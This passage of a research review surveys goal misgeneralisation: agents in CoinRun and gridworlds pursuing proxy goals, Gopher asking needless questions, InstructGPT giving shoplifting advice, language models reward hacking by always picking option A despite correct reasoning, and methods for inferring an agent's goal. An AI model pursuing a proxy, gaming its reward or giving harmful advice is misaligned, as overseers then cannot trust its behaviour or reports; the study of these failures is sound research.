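| Training: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 (best) | 4 |
| New: cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 (best) |

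In both training choices Alice took the only non-stop flight, so a strong enough dislike of stops explains both. The data fit both sets of weights, and the assistant books the wrong flight when the number of stops no longer determines which one Alice prefers.

The example also shows what "capable" means. Shah and colleagues count changing the three weights directly as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of booking the flight Alice wants, but not of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because its formula has no term for that.

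The definition's only requirement for the training data is correct feedback. A case can therefore qualify whether the data fitted both goals exactly or included evidence to tell them apart, which the system failed to learn from.

### Monsters, shields and trees

Monster Gridworld is a game on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns 1 point for an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, it loses nothing, and the shield and the monster both disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

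Early in an episode, a shield can be worth more than an apple, because a monster keeps attacking until a shield destroys it. In one published episode, the agent lost 4 points in three steps before it picked up a shield.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but after that a trained agent has often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields even then, and they collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

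Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on short episodes picked up shields more often than an agent moving at random, while those trained on longer episodes picked them up about as often as the random agent. A loss of skill would not produce this pattern.

The researchers point out that training contained the information needed to distinguish the goals. The agents earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield, so a person reading the rewards could work out that shields were useful only as protection. But reinforcement learning adjusts what an agent does in the situations it meets, and collecting shields was a good idea in nearly all of them. An agent that always preferred shields would have lost reward only in the occasional steps when no monsters were left.

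Short episodes of Monster Gridworld contain rare cases that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, so the critics' argument about ambiguous data does not apply to them. The failure was also partial, as the agents' behaviour lay between preferring shields only when there were monsters and always preferring them.

In Tree Gridworld the agent learns continuously, with no separate test phase. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 22% with five trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent is so bad at chopping that any improvement raises its reward, so its experience fits both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". It then usually cuts down all the trees and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably.

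The agent eventually collected data that resolved the ambiguity, but it had to destroy the trees to do so. In other runs, the researchers made it impossible for trees to regrow once none were left, and the agent never recovered.

### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues found another example in an existing agent from research on cultural transmission, or learning from others. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that is not given in advance. It gets a reward for going to the correct next sphere and a penalty for going to a wrong one. Its observations include its past rewards.

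In training, the world sometimes contains a partner, a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order and may vanish partway through the episode. The agent learns to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner has gone.

In the test, the researchers paired the agent with a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the bot around the obstacles, received repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure.

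Every partner in training visited the spheres in the right order, so whenever a partner was present, following it also meant visiting the spheres correctly. This part of the data was therefore ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun's. Unlike the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, which sees only the picture on the screen, this agent observes every penalty, so it gets evidence against the proxy during the test. Shah and colleagues say that it could in principle easily realise that it was visiting the wrong spheres.

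However, an agent can observe a penalty without having learned how to respond to it. No partner misled the agent in training, so it never had to learn to abandon one. One could argue that it lacked a skill rather than that it had the wrong goal. Under the definition, this depends on whether a little tuning would teach it to leave a misleading partner. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, but Shah and colleagues do not report how much of that training it would need.

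### Gopher and the unnecessary question

The next example uses a prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues. In each dialogue, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer.

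The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher produced the right questions when there were one, two or three unknowns. When there were none, it tended to produce a needless question before answering, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2.

At least three rules fit the ten dialogues:

| Rule | Questions with 0 unknowns | 1 unknown | 2 unknowns | 3 unknowns |
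|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour matches the last rule. The ten dialogues fit both that rule and the first, since each has exactly two unknowns. But the prompt first describes the computer as providing the value "when the values of all variables are known", which favours answering 6 + 2 at once. The prompt as a whole is therefore less ambiguous than the dialogues alone, but Gopher followed the pattern in the dialogues rather than the description.

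Gopher can add 6 and 2, since it gave the right answer after its question. Adding a dialogue with no unknowns to the prompt could test whether it is capable, in the researchers' sense, of the whole task.

### InstructGPT and faulty specifications

In all the examples so far, the feedback was correct, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from faulty specification. Shah and colleagues explain the difference using three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they write down as the scoring rule, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. The specification is faulty if the scoring rule differs from what the designers want, whereas goal misgeneralisation is a mismatch between the scoring rule and the behaviour.

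The gap can be hard to locate, as the example of InstructGPT shows. OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training the language model GPT-3, using human preferences between answers, to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice.

Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. The additional training may have included so few harmful questions that the data fitted both "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful", and the model learned the simpler rule. Alternatively, the people who compared the answers may have preferred informative ones even when the question was harmful, because they were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. In that case, the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault lies in the specification.

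Whether InstructGPT's advice on stealing is an example of goal misgeneralisation depends on how its raters would have judged a polite refusal. It is one if they would have preferred the refusal, but if they would have preferred the advice, the specification was faulty. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings for such questions were noisy, with only some raters favouring the harmful answer, so Shah and colleagues list it only as a possible example.

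This uncertainty does not arise in CoinRun, because anyone can check the code to see what the reward would be on levels left out of training. When the feedback comes from people, we can only guess how they would have judged cases they were never asked about. Whether a failure counts as faulty specification or goal misgeneralisation then depends on a judgement that may be impossible to recover.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two problems can also occur together, when a system generalises badly from a goal that its designers specified imperfectly, and argues that either problem is enough to produce a misaligned agent. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Better ratings of harmful answers would fix a faulty specification, while goal misgeneralisation calls for training on more harmful questions.

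### Language models trained on two rules at once

More recent experiments avoid the uncertainty about InstructGPT by training language models on data that researchers constructed to fit two rules. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, describe an experiment close to a CoinRun for language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 four-option school mathematics questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was right every time, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

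The models then answered 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, roughly the score expected from always choosing A. The same model trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

The written reasoning gives unusually direct evidence that some of these models had kept their skills. One model worked out that the answer was 2 dollars, which was option D, and then selected A. A separate language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong answer despite reasoning that supported the correct one on about 66% of the test questions. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but for the same model trained on shuffled answers the two figures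 were only 6% and 0%.

Larger Qwen2.5 models remained highly accurate after the same training. They may have earned nearly full reward by solving the problems from the start, leaving training little to change, but Mishra and colleagues did not test this. They conclude that size alone does not determine which models fail. The data were equally ambiguous for every model, so differences in the outcome must come from the models and the training process.

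Earlier training can also determine which rule a model adopts. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained language models to assign ships' crews to trading runs in an invented world. A model could choose the cheapest crew, a motive the paper calls "Coin", or follow the "Charter", a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions cost.

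The main experiment had several stages:

1. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents describing AI dispatchers that followed either the Charter or Coin.
2. They gave it general training in following instructions.
3. They trained it on 8,192 examples of assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.
4. They tested it on assignments where the two motives conflicted.

In a further version, they replaced 2% of the examples in the third stage, or 164 of them, with ones that favoured the motive opposed to the documents. The results for their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, were:

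| Motive in the documents | Follows that motive after ambiguous examples only | Follows it when 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Coin | 92% | 46% |

When all 8,192 examples were ambiguous, the models trained on Charter documents and those trained on Coin documents made opposite choices in most tests, even though both groups saw the same examples. This agrees with Brown and Young's finding that agents in small mazes tended to keep preferences from an earlier stage of training. But 164 unambiguous examples were enough to outweigh 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents.

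These few examples had a larger effect than their number suggests. A model that followed the Charter in all 8,192 examples would still have matched 98% of them. In Cheese in the Corner, by contrast, thousands of distinguishing levels did not change what the agents did. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why the results were not the same, but together they show that no fixed share of distinguishing examples is safe or dangerous in general.

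If the designers want the cheapest crew, the 2% (164 examples) correct a model that had adopted the wrong motive. If they want the Charter followed, the same examples are mistakes in the feedback, and the resulting model has learned from a faulty specification.

The effect also depended on the training method. In a different model, the Charter documents raised the rate of following the Charter by 34% after supervised training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues caution that they trained only one model for most conditions, and that assigning crews is a simple task.

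A single line added to each training example can similarly affect which of two traits a model keeps. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to ordinary conversation. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without the instruction, the new model answered in English, still often in capitals. After training with an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

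Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. With the instruction added, the same answers also fit the rule "speak Spanish when told to". The data are still ambiguous, because a model that always spoke Spanish would fit them just as well, but the instruction changes which rule training favours.

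### Designed failures and found ones

A sceptic could object that researchers built all these examples to fail. If they design a game so that a proxy works in training but fails in the test, it is no surprise that an agent learns the proxy.

Shah and colleagues say they designed Monster Gridworld, Tree Gridworld and the Gopher prompt, and describe only the imitating agent and InstructGPT as found "in the wild". Monster Gridworld took a good deal of adjustment. In one early version the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. They also dropped several ideas that produced no clear example. Since InstructGPT may be a case of faulty specification, the imitating agent is the only one of the five examples that clearly shows goal misgeneralisation and was not designed to do so.

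This is a good objection to any claim about how often goal misgeneralisation happens, but not to the claim that it can happen, since one genuine case is enough to establish that. Shah and colleagues concede that many of their examples were deliberately designed and so provide little evidence about how likely the problem is in practice. They suggest measuring this by taking features that stay fixed in training, varying them in tests, and counting how many lead to goal misgeneralisation. The experiments with option A and the trading crews cannot provide such an estimate either, because the researchers chose the conflicting rules in advance.

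Unintended failures in released models are better evidence. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for prompts that trigger a normally useful behaviour in the wrong context. For instance, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Contradicting users is useful when they are wrong, but here the model did it when the sum was correct.

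They searched for unwarranted contradictions in six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of the 75 prompts and responses that the search returned for each model, between 9% and 52% were real failures. The search kept refining its prompts to provoke failures, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. But the failures were not flukes, since rephrased versions of the worst prompts usually still failed tens of per cent of the time across the kinds of misplaced behaviour they studied.

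The developers of the commercial models do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its open model, Tülu 3. This model sometimes denies true facts. For example, if asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answers that he did not invent it. Murray and colleagues traced this to about 250 training examples in which someone asks when a famous person invented something that person did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The correct response in all of these examples was to reject the premise, so they fit both "reject false claims about inventions" and "reject any question of this form".

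To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models with different numbers of such examples. Models rejected fewer true facts when the training data contained fewer false inventions, or when it also contained questions about true ones. In every case they still rejected over 90% of the false claims. About 250 examples out of 940,000 had been enough to produce the error, and nobody had noticed that they included no true inventions.

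Tülu 3 is thus a case of ambiguous training data that arose by accident in a model people use. Whether it is also a case of goal misgeneralisation is less clear. An agent that runs past a coin has to clear a series of obstacles to reach the wall, and the goal of reaching the wall explains why its many different moves fit together. Contradicting one kind of question takes a single step, so calling it a goal adds little to calling it a habit.

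## How to tell which goal an agent pursues

Attributing a goal to a system is useful when the goal predicts more than a list of the system's habits would. Researchers could describe the CoinRun agent as trying to reach the right-hand end, or as following a rule such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way". To claim that the agent has the wrong goal, they need to show that a particular goal explains its behaviour better than such a rule does, and better than other goals do.

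### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the comparison between goals and rules into a calculation. It calls a system a *device* when an observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* when the observer describes it by what it is trying to achieve. An observer can describe any system either way, but one description usually works better. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which the stone "wanting" to reach the ground would not explain. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead, so it is also a rule. But writing out that rule takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

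The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a list of possible devices, and gives each item a prior weight η. If τ is the path the system took, the two quantities to compare are

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) × p(τ | R), summed over the goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d) × p(τ | d), summed over the devices d

These weighted averages are called the agent mixture and the device mixture. The term p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing goal R would take that path. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They then average over the possible values of ε. If agents and devices start with equal odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

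P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The calculation also ranks the goals. After the observer sees the path, the probability of goal R (its *posterior* probability) is proportional to η(R) × p(τ | R).

In the five-cell corridor, suppose the only goals on the list are the coin and the right-hand end, with equal weights, and ε is 0.1. When the coin is on the right, moving right twice is the best choice under both goals. This path has a probability of 0.81 (0.9²) under either goal, so the odds stay even however many such episodes the observer watches. If the agent also moves right twice when the coin is on the left, that path has a probability of 0.81 if its goal is the right-hand end and 0.01 (0.1²) if its goal is the coin. After that one episode, the posterior probability of the right-hand end is about 99%.

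The corridor is too simple to show whether the system is an agent. Suppose we add two goals to the list, the left-hand end and the end without the coin. An agent with any of the four goals moves just like one of four simple devices: always go right, go to the coin, always go left, and go away from the coin. If we weight the four goals equally and the four devices equally, an agent and a device are equally likely to produce any given behaviour, so the probability that the system is an agent stays at 50% whatever it does. A goal explains behaviour better than a simple rule only if it accounts for many different moves, as when an agent reaches the same corner through different mazes.

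Orseau and colleagues tried the method on paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of 7 means one description makes the path about 1,100 times as probable as the other.

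| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results depend on what the observer puts on the lists. For the path with a change of target, the figure was 30.3 when the agent mixture allowed goals to change. When it didn't, the figure was 92.1 and the path looked like the work of a device. Similarly, the wall-follower might have seemed more like an agent if "avoid walls" had been a possible goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability, relative to the observer's background knowledge.

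### A formal definition and its first test

Langosco and colleagues use these mixtures to define goal misgeneralisation formally. Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns a low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there. The second condition is meant to exclude capability failures. The posterior over goals then indicates which goal the agent is pursuing.

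The two conditions are not enough without that last step. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to go to the balloon that took it 66 steps to reach, but stopped the episode after 50. The agent would earn no reward, and its path might still look more like an agent's than a device's. It would meet both conditions even though it was clumsily pursuing the intended goal. The informal version of the definition excludes this case because it requires the agent to appear to optimise a different reward.

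The researchers tested the definition on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were all the accessible squares, including the one where the goal actually was. The table again gives negative logarithms:

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old position after the goal has moved (misgeneralisation) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
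| Mostly random moves from a new start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralising path, the difference of 15.9 makes the agent description about 8 million times as probable as the device description, if these are natural logarithms. For the capability failure, neither description explains the random moves well, and the odds in favour of a device are only about 14 to 1. "Device" here means little more than that no goal on the list helps explain the moves.

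A program, not a trained agent, produced these paths. To imitate misgeneralisation, it took the shortest route to the goal's old position. To imitate a capability failure, it moved at random for 50 steps, but if it crossed the route from the old start to the old goal, it followed that route instead. The test therefore shows that the calculation can recover a distinction that the researchers built into the paths. A trained network that loses its competence may behave quite differently. It might repeat one useless manoeuvre, for example, and a simple device could explain that behaviour very well.

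Applying the definition to CoinRun would require a weighted list of goals for the whole game and the probability of the agent's moves under each goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that useful weights are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. They instead watched how their trained agents behaved, then proposed a goal, and considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy existed.

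### Moving right or reaching the wall

Other tests can narrow down the proxy without this calculation. The CoinRun agent's critic estimates how much reward is still to come, so one test is whether the estimate rises when a coin is in view. Langosco and colleagues compared the average estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

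They also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that the coin might still matter to some extent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite Atrey and colleagues (2019), who showed that similar maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour and argued that researchers should also change the situation and see what the agent does.

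Langosco and colleagues made CoinRun's end wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall or to keep moving right. In ordinary levels the wall stops the character, so both goals lead to the same place. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and continued to the right. If it had a 3% chance of stopping each time, it would pass through all 114 times only about 3% of the time (0.97¹¹⁴ ≈ 0.03).

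In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the character was just left of the wall. An agent guided by that estimate would have stayed there or come back. This showed that the actor and critic had learned different proxies, "move right" for the actor and "be at the wall" for the critic.

The agent's behaviour depends on the actor's proxy, and deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent plays. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. Langosco and colleagues point out that, conversely, a critic might learn the correct values while the actor misgeneralises. A value estimate that matches the intended goal therefore doesn't prove that the agent will act on that goal.

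The critic would influence the actor again if training resumed. Suppose the new levels had walls the agent could pass through and coins in new places. When the agent went through the wall, the critic's estimate would fall, and the training program would treat that step as worse than expected. At first, this would probably teach the actor to stay near the wall. The critic's influence on the actor would change again as the critic learned that the wall no longer brought a reward. So when one network contains two proxies, its current behaviour is a poor guide to what it would learn next.

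The permeable wall also makes the agent look somewhat more like a device. If it had turned back after overshooting, its different moves would have served a single destination. Continuing to the right fits the rule "go right and clear whatever is in the way" as well as it fits a goal. Calling this a goal is still defensible, because clearing the obstacles takes many well-timed moves, all of which carry the character to the right. The maze agent that goes to the upper right corner is a clearer case of pursuing a goal, since in a new maze it often has to move away from the corner to get there.

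### Whether the agent recognises a moved coin

Langosco and colleagues introduce the CoinRun result by suggesting that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. One could therefore object that the agent does pursue coins but can detect them only beside the end wall. It would then run past a moved coin because it failed to see the coin, which is a capability failure. Running right would also make sense, because in training the coin was out of view for most of the level and going right was the way to find it.

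Armstrong and colleagues published a picture of an agent jumping against the wall with a coin behind it. This does not answer the objection, because the network may not have detected the coin even though it was in the image.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post by members of the original team, looked inside the CoinRun agent that another group had published. Earlier work on that agent had found that the critic appeared to attach positive value to the coin in ordinary levels, and that one internal feature seemed to detect coins. When the team repeated the analysis with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive value. Coins now appeared in several features, some of which mixed them with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called the results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed sensitive to the coin in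 some way, but how it detected coins depended on their surroundings.

In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton, one of the developers of Procgen, gave two possible reasons why the coin would lose its value. The earlier layers might respond less to a moved coin, or the later layers might give less weight to that response, and he thought it was probably a mixture of both. He also noted that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the coin's position was not the only change. Even so, he had no doubt that "trying to get to the end of the level" was the best description of the agent.

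Hilton's distinction suggests one way to settle the matter, which is to freeze the earlier layers and retrain only the later ones on levels with moved coins. If the agent quickly learns to fetch the coins, the earlier layers were already detecting them. Shah and colleagues use a similar test of capability, checking whether a little tuning is enough, but it does not show which part of the network had to change.

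In a more direct test, which leaves the weights unchanged, researchers would record the internal activity that a coin produces beside the end wall, then insert that activity at the position of a moved coin. If the agent then went to the coin, it had been failing to recognise the coin, which would be a capability failure. If the agent still ran past, a wrong goal would be the better explanation.

This test could also have no clear answer. Training never required the network to represent the coin separately from the wall, so it may have a single feature for "coin beside the end wall". In that case, there would be no fact about whether the network fails to recognise coins elsewhere or recognises them but does not pursue them.

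Another way to attribute a goal is to ask whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were already guaranteed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies this idea to the CoinRun agents that Shah and colleagues trained. The agent trained only with coins at the far right would not change its behaviour if it were sure to get the coin, so it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with varied coin positions would stop heading for the end if the coin were right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. The test separates the two agents well, but the recognition objection still applies, because an agent that cannot detect a moved coin will fail to adapt in the same way as one that is not pursuing coins.

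### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues ran a test on their maze agent that was much like inserting a coin signal. The agent had trained with the cheese in a five-by-five block at the upper right. About halfway through, its network represents the picture of the maze as 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that marked the position of the cheese wherever it was.

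A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting what the agent does. To test whether these 11 channels affect its moves, the researchers ran the agent in one maze while replacing the channels' contents with their contents from a second maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most probable move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry other information.

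The researchers could even redirect the agent by setting one number out of 32,768, in a single channel, to +5.5. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. The average probability of each move along the route to the chosen square was 0.695, compared with 0.647 for one channel.

But the researchers could not send the agent everywhere, and the edit worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the upper right corner. This bears on the recognition objection. The researchers had supplied the signal for cheese themselves, and the agent still sometimes ignored it, so a failure to detect the cheese is unlikely to explain why this network goes to the corner. The evidence is not conclusive, because moving the real cheese affected the agent more than any edit did, which suggests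 that the network has other ways of tracking cheese. It is also not direct evidence about CoinRun, where the network may have had less need to locate the coin.

The two goals also seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted this difference as the agent chose its moves. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, often behaving as if there were none. Adding a similar difference, recorded by moving the top of the maze higher, made it more likely to head for the corner. The two edits could be combined without interfering with each other. But adding the cheese difference did not make the agent pursue cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less likely to head for the corner.

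If the list of possible goals contains only "cheese" and "corner", the posterior will be higher for whichever the agent pursued more often in the sampled mazes. A goal that combines the two, with nearby cheese taking priority, would fit better. The agent mixture that allowed for changes of target would fit imperfectly, because it treats the changes as random.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a related approach to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moves through grid worlds. The researchers train small classifiers to decode a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. They then judge its moves against both the decoded map and the real one, because an agent with a mistaken map can miss the goal even when its moves make sense given that map.

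The same comparison would help in CoinRun when an agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level to reach the end. This behaviour would be consistent with a desire for coins if the agent's decoded map left out the coin, but not if the map showed it. However, a classifier may find information that the network contains but never uses, so researchers would still need edits like those in the maze to show that the map affects the agent's moves.

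### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The agents-and-devices method gives the probability that a system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a goal. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer predicts the system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing the goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

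For a single choice, the model of a goal-directed agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × u), where u is the expected score for that action and β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The observer uses whichever β predicts the actual behaviour best. The result is

goal-directedness = average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

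where n is the number of available actions.

In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

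We can apply the measure to an agent that always goes right in the corridor, treating each episode as one choice between the ends:

| Position of the coin | Score for the coin goal | Score for the right-end goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On each side half the time | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always on the left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first row repeats the ambiguity of the training data. In the second row, the coin no longer helps to predict what the agent does. The coin gets a high score in the last row because the measure scores perfect avoidance like perfect pursuit, since both are unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest giving a negative sign to behaviour that scores worse than random. A test that mixes coin positions is more informative than one that always reverses them.

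They also tested optimal agents in a small grid where the target region covered between one and four squares. As the region grew, the agents' scores for the true goal fell, because more policies would succeed without aiming for it. But when an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the agents' moves, the score stayed high. The agents went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted their moves better than the goal they had been given. An agent that does exactly what its designers want can therefore appear to have a proxy goal. Showing goal misgeneralisation requires both a proxy that predicts the behaviour better and evidence that the agent does badly on the intended goal when the two conflict.

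The result also depends on which variables a goal can refer to. If a goal can refer to the agent's own actions, every policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing other variables, such as the agent's position, but a poor choice of variables can make the measure miss a real goal. The result depends on the levels too, because two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment.

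MacDermott and colleagues suggest that "true" goals might be the ones that keep predicting behaviour when the situation changes, while "spurious" ones predict it only in some settings. They leave this to future work, but the CoinRun experiments informally test goals in this way. "Get the coin" stopped predicting the agent's behaviour when the researchers moved the coin, and "reach the wall" stopped when they made the wall permeable. "Move right" predicted the behaviour in both tests.

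### Beliefs, goals and untested levels

How far such a prediction extends to untested levels is a separate problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that has a causal model of its environment, correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training, and always takes the action with the highest expected score under that model. Even under these generous assumptions, the agent's behaviour in training may not determine what it will do elsewhere.

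In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and an observer records each patient's blood pressure and outcome. Two causal models match these records exactly. Suppose another drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at a particular value. Under the first model, treatment 1 would then succeed for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer doesn't know which model the system uses, so can't predict which treatment it would choose in that case.

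Bellot and colleagues calculate when an observer can rule out a choice. The smallest advantage that treatment 1 could have over treatment 0, among all the models that fit the records, is

P₁(z and success) + P₀(z and failure) − 1

where P₁ and P₀ are probabilities in training under each treatment. Here this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The corresponding figure for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if one of these figures is positive. Neither probability in the formula can exceed the share of patients who already have blood pressure z, so that share has to be more than half. If a situation almost never occurs in training, the figure falls towards −1 and the records reveal nothing about which action the system would prefer. CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle were entirely absent from training.

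An observer who knows that something has changed but has no idea how can never rule out any choice (the paper's Theorem 3). Watching the agent in further environments narrows the possibilities (Theorem 2), which is a formal reason to test on many kinds of level.

These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. If the agent may have learned a proxy, the limits widen. Suppose that when a treatment succeeds by the official measure, it also succeeds by the system's own measure at least 90% of the time. The two figures then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumption about how the measures are related, both are −1. These worst-case results limit what an observer can guarantee, but they do not show that ordinary predictions are likely to be wrong, such as the prediction that the CoinRun agent will go right in the next level of a familiar kind.

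The analysis by Bellot and colleagues also suggests that a CoinRun agent might have a wrong belief rather than a wrong goal. It might care only about reward and believe that the reward is at the right-hand end. It would then play exactly like an agent that cared about the right-hand end itself. If the agents had memory, researchers could distinguish them by letting them discover that the end gives no reward, since only the agent with the wrong belief would have a reason to change course. The networks in the original CoinRun experiment have no memory, so they cannot learn this after training, and both explanations predict the same moves in every level.

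*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness depends on who is describing the system and can't be measured objectively. Behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and probes of a network's internals depend on how researchers interpret its internal states. The corridor supports the first point, because adding two goals to the list removed any evidence of an agent. The second point applies to "cheese-tracking", which is an interpretation of 11 grids of numbers, although it led to predictions about the edits that could have turned out false.

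Researchers can still test one goal against another despite this dependence on the observer. Two observers may start with very different weights for "get the coin" and "move right", but if each considers both goals possible, they will agree after watching enough levels where the coin has been moved. They may never agree on whether "move right" is the agent's goal or just a rule it follows, because both descriptions can predict the same moves.

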